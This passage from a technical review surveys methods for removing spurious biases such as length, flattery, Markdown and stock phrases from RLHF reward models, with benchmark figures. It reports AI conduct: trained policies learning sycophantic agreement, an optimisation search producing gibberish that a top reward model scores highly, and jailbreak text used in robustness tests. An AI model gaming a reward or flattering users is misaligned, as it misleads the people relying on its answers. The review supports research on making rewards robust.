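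Calculating *a* requires gradients and the curvature of the loss, which take a lot of compute to obtain for a large model. Calculating the lead *z* only requires scoring the two answers. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed and vary in the same proportions as in the strict pairs, the expected influence of a tie with lead *z* is proportional to *z* · tanh(*z*/2). This always grows with the size of the lead, so a rule that takes little compute is to pick the ties on which the model's scores differ most. A tie with a lead of 2 has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a lead of 0.5.

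In log-linear simulations, the predicted influence of single ties had the correct sign 99.8 per cent of the time. Training on 100 ties chosen by the low-compute rule helped as much as training on about 300 random ones. With a neural network, 500 chosen ties worked better than 1,500 random ones when the correlations were reversed.

Moya and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks. In a new version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1 per cent with 500 chosen ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In the other task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, and the researchers inserted more emojis into the safe answer in most training pairs. The corresponding figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent, so even the chosen ties left much of the bias in place. On the hotel task, the rule that needs less computation did about as well as choosing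 ties by estimated influence, and on the emoji task it did better. The advantage over random choice narrowed as the number of ties selected approached the number available.

The researchers built these ties by taking a winning answer and changing only its spurious features, so they could be confident that quality stayed the same. If people had judged which pairs were ties, some pairs would differ in quality without anyone noticing. A reasonably good model would tend to score the better answer in those pairs well above the other, and a rule that picks the largest score gaps would select them first. Training on them with random labels would then weaken the reward for quality. Selecting pairs this way therefore makes it more important that the ties are real, and Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work.

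### Who decides that two answers are equal

One objection to training on ties is that a judge can certify only that two answers look equally good. If flattery makes an answer look better than it is, a judge will call a flattering answer tied with a plainer one that is actually better. The experiments with near-ties don't address this, because the small differences in quality there were independent of the spurious features, while errors caused by flattery are not.

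Suppose a judge counts one unit of flattery as half a unit of quality. The judge will call two answers tied when one has an extra unit of flattery and the other has an extra half unit of quality. A model that learns to score them equally gives flattery half the weight of quality. This improves a model that previously gave flattery 80 per cent of the weight of quality, but worsens one that gave it 20 per cent.

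The researchers grant that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available, but argue that ties can still bring it up to that level. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, reflect a quick impression, while an expert who checks the facts in two answers is harder to mislead. Training on answers the expert judges to be tied would reduce the weight on features that influence only the quick impression. The researchers offer the method to correct what models learn from accurate preferences, and do not expect it to repair wrong labels.

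This reply is sound but limited, because none of their experiments used ties that people had judged. The method should be most reliable where someone can check quality directly. For example, anyone can verify that "102" and a padded answer ending in "102" are equally correct answers to 17 × 6, though not that they are equally useful. Judging that two pieces of legal advice are equally good may take as much expertise as choosing the better one.

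## Training on rewritten answers

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues at Google DeepMind and three other institutions, produces ties in bulk by matching pairs of answers with unrelated questions. For example, two pieces of legal advice are both useless as answers to a question about pasta, and recognizing this doesn't require judging the advice. Crome also has a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one chosen respect, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. Engineers do not have to list spurious features in advance. Crome made reward models considerably more accurate on several benchmarks, but a policy trained with it still wrote answers almost as long as before.

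### The causal graph

Srivastava and colleagues use a causal diagram to describe their ideal reward, which ignores spurious features. In the diagram, the question determines which attributes an answer needs. Spurious features have no arrow to the true reward, but they have two-way links to the question and to the relevant attributes. For example, a writer who checks facts carefully may also write at length, though another writer may do only one of these.

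That ideal gives two ways to build training data. If two answers match in every relevant attribute, their true rewards are equal however much they differ otherwise, so they form a tie. If they differ in only one relevant attribute, any difference in reward must come from it, so they form a preference pair about that attribute. Nobody knows the true list of attributes, so a language model, called the oracle by Srivastava and colleagues, proposes a list for each question.

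### One question through the pipeline

The original data come from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs. One prompt is a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains in its table how greenhouse gases trap heat, gives an example of a change in land use, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a sparser table and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist.

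The oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five attributes that matter for this question: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then lists five things that raise or lower each one. Under clarity, for example, it lists references to sources the reader cannot see. Format matters here because the user asked for a table, although engineers would probably put it on a general list of spurious features.

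Next, the oracle writes five worse versions of the preferred answer and five better versions of the rejected one, changing one attribute each time. In the less accurate version, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat. In the less complete one, the description cells are empty. In the worse-formatted one, the same words appear without a table. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is the winner.

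A language model then checks that each rewrite noticeably changed the attribute it was meant to change and kept the others the same. Nine of the ten rewrites passed. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed, perhaps because it had also lost the table's heading row.

To make a tie, the pipeline keeps two answers and replaces the question. The two answers about global warming could go with a question about serial cables, for example. (In the published example, the answers discuss a seventeenth-century play and the new question is about serial cables.)

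The pipeline now has about 20 synthetic pairs for every original one, and a filter reduces them to about 2.5. An ordinary reward model, trained on the original pairs, predicts the winner of each synthetic pair. A preference pair stays only if this model gives the labelled winner less than an 80 per cent chance, and a tie stays only if the model gives one answer more than a 70 per cent chance. The filter favours pairs the ordinary model gets wrong. It also favours mislabelled pairs, because an accurate model's predictions would conflict with their labels.

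The final reward model trains on the original and synthetic pairs together. Preference pairs use the usual loss, and ties use a loss equivalent to picking the preferred answer by coin flip.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that reuses answers from other prompts. In the main experiments, all three were pairwise models, which take two answers together and predict the better one. RewardBench tests them on preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench alters those pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos or irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

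| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome did slightly worse on held-out pairs from its own training source, as one would expect if spurious features help predict the labels there. Its lead over RRM on RewardBench was smaller, at 2.0 points, for reward models that score each answer separately, the usual kind in RLHF. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome had the highest overall accuracy but scored 61.8 per cent on mathematics, below RRM (66.1) and the ordinary model (63.9).

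Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench alterations, but about 60 per cent of its average lead came from four that add a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Crome's accuracy was 31 points below RRM's on an alteration that puts the losing program after the winning one, where it never runs.

Crome's oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 85.0 per cent when it judged the RewardBench pairs directly, so Crome did not merely copy its judgement. Extra data does not explain the gain either, since RRM scored only 82.6 per cent with 50 per cent more training examples.

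### Choosing among many answers

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection among answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small language model. When the reward models selected from 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's in 22 per cent. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Crome's choices were also correct more often than those of the other two, but by a few points at most, because all the accuracies were between about 85 and 89 per cent.

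WildGuardTest contains harmless and harmful prompts, and some of the harmful ones are disguised. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts for which the selected answer was harmful.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

As the number of answers grew, Crome's advantage increased, but harmful answers became more common under all three reward models. Refusals of harmless prompts became rarer, falling from 7.6 to 6.0 per cent with Crome. All three reward models seem to score compliance above refusal, though Crome seems to have weakened this bias.

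### What the question swap teaches

Making an answer more accurate often makes it longer, so a rewrite can change spurious features along with the relevant one. The question swap is meant to correct for this. After the swap, neither answer addresses the question, so every difference between them is irrelevant, including differences nobody has thought of. Labeling them a tie trains the reward model to ignore length, bullet points and flattery at once.

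However, a reward model can satisfy such ties without learning to ignore these features in answers that do address the question. Suppose its score is

t(x, y) · [quality + 0.2 × length],

where t is 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 if it does not. Both answers in a swapped pair score 0, so the tie holds perfectly, but length still earns 0.2 points per unit in every answer a policy is likely to write. Srivastava and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that swapped ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers.

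Srivastava and colleagues' own comparisons fit this concern. With rewrites alone, Crome led RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench and 9.2 on reWordBench. Adding swapped ties increased the lead on RewardBench to 5.4 points but reduced it on reWordBench to 8.1. They also tried ties between answers that do address the question, rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's relevant content while keeping its own style. With these, Crome led by 12.5 points on reWordBench but only 3.4 on RewardBench. They chose the question swap for its higher RewardBench score and because the matching rewrites were imperfect. The matching rewrites look like the better choice for robustness to irrelevant changes.

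### Dependence on the oracle

Crome uses a list of relevant features instead of a list of spurious ones, so a bad list lowers its accuracy. When Srivastava and colleagues told the oracle to vary emojis, length, formatting, fluency and passive voice as if these determined quality, accuracy on RewardBench was clearly lower than with the proper attributes. With a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome scored 85.2 per cent on RewardBench and 67.9 per cent on reWordBench, still above RRM. Ratings from two language models put the overlap between this oracle's attributes and Gemini's at about three and a half out of five per question. This overlap is only weak evidence that the attributes are right, since language models may share the same biases.

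Sometimes an oracle has no agreed answer to find. RewardBench includes a request for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and counts a refusal as the better answer. All three reward models scored the answer with the draft higher, and many people would also prefer it.

The method also needs each rewrite to change only the target attribute, and the global warming example shows how hard this is to check. The rewrite meant to improve the rejected answer's accuracy also removed a reference to the missing "Table 1". The oracle had listed that reference as a fault of clarity and format, so the rewrite improved all three attributes, yet it passed the check. A reward model trained on this pair gets credit for preferring the better answer even if it responds only to the removal of the reference.

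Checks on the whole dataset were more reassuring. Length differences between the winning and losing answers clustered closer to zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original ones, and improving an answer did not make it more sycophantic, according to a language-model judge. These checks cover two well-known features, so they could not have shown whether the oracle tends to add a favourite word when it improves an answer, which would teach the reward model a new spurious feature.

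### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The swapped ties have a predecessor in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which needs no rewritten answers. For each prompt, the method borrows answers written for other prompts. It labels any answer to the prompt itself, including the rejected one, as better than a borrowed answer, and it labels two borrowed answers as a tie. If winning answers in the original data often use bold type, some of the borrowed answers that now lose will use it too, so bold type predicts the label less well.

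With a larger mixture of 700,000 preference pairs, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. The ties contributed little. A policy trained with DPO on the reward model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5 per cent with the ties and 51.7 per cent without them.

Borrowed answers are too easy to reject, because a reward model only has to check the topic. For example, a pair with a borrowed answer might teach the model that "112" is a better answer to 17 × 6 than advice about fences. Crome's rewrites can teach it that "102", the correct answer, is better than "112".

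### Penalizing dependence on a named feature

If engineers already know which feature is spurious, they can change the loss instead of the data. Wang and colleagues group answers by that feature, for example into ranges of length, and penalize differences between the groups' score distributions. They measure these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two groups' averages for any function in a chosen family. One version of the penalty compares all answers, while a conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

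To test the penalty, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80 per cent of chosen answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones, then trained policies with PPO. On their measure, which uses 50 sampled answers per prompt, the sycophancy rate was 92.7 per cent with an ordinary reward model, 62.6 per cent with the penalty on all answers and 19.8 per cent with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty may have done better because the phrase was more common in correct answers. Equalizing scores across all answers then conflicts with rewarding correctness, and equalizing them only among chosen answers avoids that conflict.

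The conditional penalty did not always give the best results, however. In another experiment, policies learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data in which every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as a film's music. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy from about 74 to about 59 per cent, while the penalty on all answers raised it to about 88. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy above 94 per cent. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to future work, so an engineer would have to try both penalties.

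### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming any features. Their method, CausalRM, turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into two shorter lists of numbers, one meant for relevant features and one for spurious ones. The reward depends only on the relevant list, and a penalty limits how much information that list can carry. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two lists together, so that neither becomes empty. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also builds its method on a causal decomposition.

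A second predictor, the adversary, is trained to predict the preference from the spurious list. Training also changes the lists to make the adversary's predictions worse, by reversing the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the part of the network that produces the lists. After training, the spurious list should contain nothing that helps predict which answer people preferred.

It is not obvious why this should remove length bias. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict the preference, so the adversary pushes it out of the spurious list. The decoder still needs length, and putting it in the relevant list lowers the preference loss. The limit on information may discourage some shortcuts, but it could equally discard a relevant feature that takes more information to represent.

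The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of chosen answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the manipulation, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. On mathematics benchmarks that differed from the training data, CausalRM predicted 85.6 per cent of preferences correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for the ordinary model.

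### Effects on trained policies

All four methods with results above produced better policies on at least one measure, but the researchers checked for few side effects. Each comparison in the table is with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model from the same study.

| Method | What someone must specify | Result for a trained policy | Other changes measured in policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Relevant attributes, through an oracle | Length-adjusted win rate 59.9%, up from 52.4% | Length; refusals of harmless prompts under best-of-N |
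| RRM | Nothing beyond the preference data | Length-adjusted win rate 52.5%, up from 33.5% | Length |
| Independence penalty | The spurious feature | Sycophantic phrase 19.8%, down from 92.7% | Accuracy and win rate, in separate experiments |
| CausalRM | Nothing beyond the preference data | Accuracy on new mathematics benchmarks 89.6%, up from 83.1% | None in the main experiments, which tested length and the stock phrase on the reward model |

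None of these checks would rule out the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

The length figures are the clearest reason to measure the policy directly. Crome was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary reward model on pairs where the correct answer was much shorter, but the policy trained with Crome wrote answers only about 4 per cent shorter than the one trained with the ordinary model. Some of the remaining length may be useful, but nothing in the benchmark results indicated that it would remain.

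RRM's effect on length also varied. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it shortened the policy's answers by 29 per cent. But when Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback alone, the resulting policy's answers were 6 per cent longer than the ordinary policy's. So the training data seem to matter as much as the method.

A reward model can predict preferences almost as accurately as another and still produce a much worse policy, as a baseline in the CausalRM experiments shows. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation without splitting it, predicted 82.5 per cent of preferences on the new mathematics benchmarks, half a percentage point below the ordinary reward model. The policy trained on InfoRM answered 49.9 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 83.1 per cent for the policy trained on the ordinary model and 80.0 per cent before reinforcement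 learning.

### Scores for gibberish

Crome and RRM both learn from fluent answers. A reward model that ignores style in fluent text may still respond strongly to patterns in text that isn't fluent. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that people would recognize as gibberish but a reward model would score highly. Its main target was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on RewardBench 2.

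Reference answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish found by optimization averaged 33.6 in one version of the search and 43.8 in another, where all 800 responses outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model did not favour nonsense in general.

This does not prove that Crome would fail in the same way. But its swapped ties compare fluent answers with each other, so they give no training signal for how gibberish should score against a good answer. RRM compares good answers with irrelevant ones, but the irrelevant ones are fluent too.

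Zhang and colleagues ran their search without a KL penalty, which would normally penalize a policy heavily for writing such text. Suppose the original model would produce a given piece of gibberish with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote it would lose 100 points, far more than the 26 it would gain over a reference answer. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be 10 points, so the policy would score higher by writing gibberish.

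## Finding and editing features inside a reward model

Most of the methods so far correct a reward model through its training data, its loss or its final scores. Engineers can also edit the internals of a trained model. As a reward model processes an answer, each layer turns the text into activations, which are lists of a few thousand numbers. The reward head, usually one linear layer, computes the score from the last of these lists. If engineers can find the part of the activations that represents length, they can remove its effect on the score without retraining. This works well for some biases, but the part that carries a bias often also carries information about quality.

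### Old and new biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five reward models as the best-of-N comparison of length corrections. Four were close to the state of the art, and the fifth, based on DeBERTa, was older. All five still had three known biases, involving length, expressions of uncertainty and sycophancy. To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The suggested answer then won in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

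Fein and colleagues also report two biases that were new for reward models. One is position bias, where accuracy depends on where the correct answer appears in a list of options. The other is sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much probability it assigned to an answer compared with the other nine. This measure's correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They interpret this as a reward for familiar phrasing, but the correlation does not control for quality, so the models may partly be rewarding better answers.

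### Removing a direction

To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues collected activations h for verbose and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The probe p is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

p = (average h for verbose − average h for concise) / (length of that difference).

To edit the model, they subtract each answer's component along p:

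h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes the whole component. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p). Suppose an answer's activations extend 3 units along the length direction, and the reward head gives 0.4 points per unit. Full removal then takes 1.2 points off the score. If the reward head gives that direction no weight, removing it changes nothing, however accurately the probe detects length.

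With α = 1 and a linear head, the verbose and concise answers used to build the probe must end up with the same average score, because their averages differed only along p. The edit therefore has to be tested on new answers. For length, Fein and colleagues measured how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. For uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. The table gives results before and after each edit.

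| | DeBERTa | Allen Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, concise correct answer (%) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 75.2 → 75.3 | 84.9 → 84.5 | 79.3 → 78.9 |
| Accuracy, verbose correct answer (%) | 83.7 → 46.6 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
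| Spread of accuracy across four answer positions (standard deviation, points) | 27.7 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |

DeBERTa favoured long answers, and without that bias it did no better than chance on the mathematics. The four newer models favoured short answers, probably because their developers had trained them to resist length bias. The length edit helped three of them considerably. The position edit did much less for the newer models than for DeBERTa.

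The edits had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five-model average fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent with the length edit and stayed at 70.1 with the uncertainty edit. But the researchers' statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

### Biases that depend on context

A direction can hold useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label that scored best correlated with the reward model's own accuracy on the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Allen model. Removing only half of each component left Skywork Llama at 0.35 and raised the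 Allen model to 0.33. So the right amount to remove differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, removing the direction for agreement cut Skywork Qwen 8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions the model had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On multiple-choice mathematics, the edit made the Allen model accept wrong suggestions more often and correct ones much less often.

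Fein and colleagues distinguish simple biases (length, uncertainty and position), which they can largely remove with one or a few directions, from complex biases (sycophancy and model style), which depend on context. Agreeing with the user is good only when the user is right, so an edit that ignores context removes good agreement along with bad.

As a further test, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. For length in the Allen model, removing the direction lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.509, about chance, so that direction held nearly all the information about length. For sycophancy, the first classifier had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with correct claims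 from agreement with wrong ones. The activations seem to represent agreement without clearly marking whether the user's claim was correct.

The evidence that style is a complex bias is weaker. Its AUC started at 0.66 to 0.85 and fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one removal, a result fairly similar to that for position bias, which is classified as simple. The researchers present their categories as a description of which biases a linear edit can fix, which is the safer way to read them.

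### Sparse autoencoders and formatting

To build a probe, someone must choose a bias and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features from activations without labeled examples. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), where TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b, and training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because only a few entries are active at once, many entries correspond to something a person can recognize, such as bold type or computer code. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and often have a language model suggest the name.

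In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these features to reduce a bias towards Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and picked the ten features that responded to the markup most strongly and consistently. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

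SteerRM was tested on RM-Bench, which presents each correct and each wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in Hard ones the wrong answer does, and in Normal ones the styles match. Across six reward models, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. A loss on Easy is expected because the models could previously use style to pick the correct answer there.

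Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, which brought overall accuracy close to chance. They conclude that this kind of editing requires sparse features. The result doesn't support so general a claim, because they subtracted the same amount from every answer, including answers with no Markdown. The probe edit subtracts only what each answer contains, and it reduced other biases without such a large drop in accuracy.

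When the researchers applied features found in one reward model to another, Tulu, its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent. Its Normal accuracy fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent, even though formatting gives neither answer an advantage in the Normal comparisons. The researchers suggest that Tulu used the same features to judge clarity and structure.

### Rewards built from named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model. Their system, SARM, cuts off the upper half of a language model, attaches a sparse autoencoder's encoder, and computes

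r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Each feature's contribution to the score is exactly wᵢzᵢ, so nobody has to guess whether it matters. A feature named "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, for example, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version with a randomly initialized encoder.

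The names of SARM's features are less certain than the arithmetic that turns feature activations into a reward. A feature named "ethical considerations" also responds to the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". The feature has a positive weight, so SARM may reward a polite ending as if it were ethical content.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Those other scores included both unsafe answers to the same prompts and answers on every other subject, so the result does not establish that the gap between safe and unsafe answers widened.

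In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used features to find faulty training data. They compared how active each feature was in the chosen and rejected answers of safety datasets, then had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the features that differed most. This left 32 safety features, which they used to score all the training pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring 4 per cent raised a small reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent when they removed pairs at random. A larger model's accuracy rose from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent, but fell to 94.3 per cent with random removal. They also reversed the labels of high-scoring pairs, which lowered safety accuracy far more than reversing the labels of random pairs.

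SAFER's top feature is another example of how a feature's name can mislead. GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes, yet it was more active in the chosen, safer answers. A refusal that explains why a request is discriminatory may also activate it, in which case the feature tracks discrimination as a topic rather than harmful content.

### Correcting the scores of reasoning steps

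Some reward models score each step of a solution, and a search procedure keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, give an example in which a step requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, and still scores 0.973. They attribute such errors to a confounder Z, a stylistic feature that influences both how a step X is written and the score Y that annotators give it. An ordinary reward model learns

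E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x),

which uses the value of Z that goes with this particular step. Backdoor adjustment, a standard method in causal inference, replaces the last factor with one that is the same for every step:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

The "do" means setting X to x directly instead of observing it. If Z is either present or absent, Song and colleagues suggest giving each case a probability of one half. Suppose the impossible step scores 0.973 with the feature present and would score 0.30 without it. Its adjusted score is the average, 0.64. A correct step that lacks the feature and scores 0.70, but would score 0.95 with it, gets 0.83 and now ranks above the impossible step. If the feature added the same amount to every step's score, any fixed probability would give the same ranking.

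The researchers find Z by training sparse autoencoders on the reward model, labeling steps as normal or wrongly high-scoring, and selecting features whose activity differs between the two groups. They report that editing these features improves accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, while editing random features has little effect.

The causal interpretation is less secure. Z is a property of the step's text, so no annotator scored the identical text without it, and the missing score has to come from the reward model with the feature edited. The result averages that model's outputs under two edits, and it is a causal effect only if those outputs match the scores annotators would have given.

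### A feature that marks a finished answer

Finding a feature by comparing groups picks up everything that differs between them, a weakness it shares with preference training. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. A small subset of its features separated the groups cleanly and seemed to represent good reasoning. But 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, whether there was a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70, and one based on short word sequences reached about 0.8.

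Most of the separation therefore reflected whether a solution was complete. Completeness is partly relevant, since an unfinished solution is usually worse, but a complete solution can still be poorly reasoned. Nagilla and colleagues did not study a reward model or edit any features, but their warning still applies to SAFER and Causal Reward Adjustment because both select features by comparing groups.

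Even a correctly named feature may have little influence on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that a feature can be strongly associated with a behaviour even when editing it has little effect. For a small edit, the effect is the dot product of the edit with the gradient of the output. In a linear reward head that gradient is w, so the effect of the probe edit depends on w·p. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also argues that a causal claim requires an intervention on the feature. The probe edits, SteerRM and SARM all intervene in this way. SAFER doesn't edit its features, so its results show that the features help to find bad data, but not that the reward model relies on them.

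### Changing the weights of training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, avoid the need for named features by estimating how each training pair affects the model's behaviour, much as Moya and colleagues did to select ties. They vary a trained reward model's parameters at random while keeping its training loss low, which gives many slightly different models. For each one they record the loss ℓⱼ on training pair j, the average training loss L, and the loss φ on a set of test comparisons. The susceptibility of φ to that pair is

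χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L).

If the models that fit the pair unusually well also do well on the test comparisons, χⱼ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the test loss.

The researchers then run this calculation in reverse. They choose a target dμ, the changes they want in several test losses, and give pair j the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)ⱼ.

Here χ is the table of all susceptibilities, and χ† is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in weights predicted to produce the target. The constant α sets the strength. The first target was a higher loss on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons and a lower one on Normal and Hard. About 5 per cent of pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. A second target had separate goals for Easy, Normal and Hard in each of five subject areas.

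A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B was retrained on the 74,508 reweighted pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| First target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Second target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The first target narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent on chat but stayed at about 29 per cent on code. Neither benchmark is an independent test, because RM-Bench also supplied the target and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They also did not train a policy on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem implies that accuracy on fixed answers cannot establish that such a policy would improve, and the same limit applies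 to the benchmark results for SteerRM, SARM and SAFER.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes, and these were large. The researchers accept that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that they know from experiment that it works at this strength.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, so it matters whether other models can reuse the weights. The first target's weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

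The researchers could investigate a serious side effect because each weight belongs to a training pair that people can read. The first target cut Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. This was largely because the method had reduced the average weight of 2,112 pairs to 0.27. In these pairs, a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long, and the method apparently reduced their weights because most of them also taught the model to favour length. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop in Easy accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

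## Scoring answers against written rubrics

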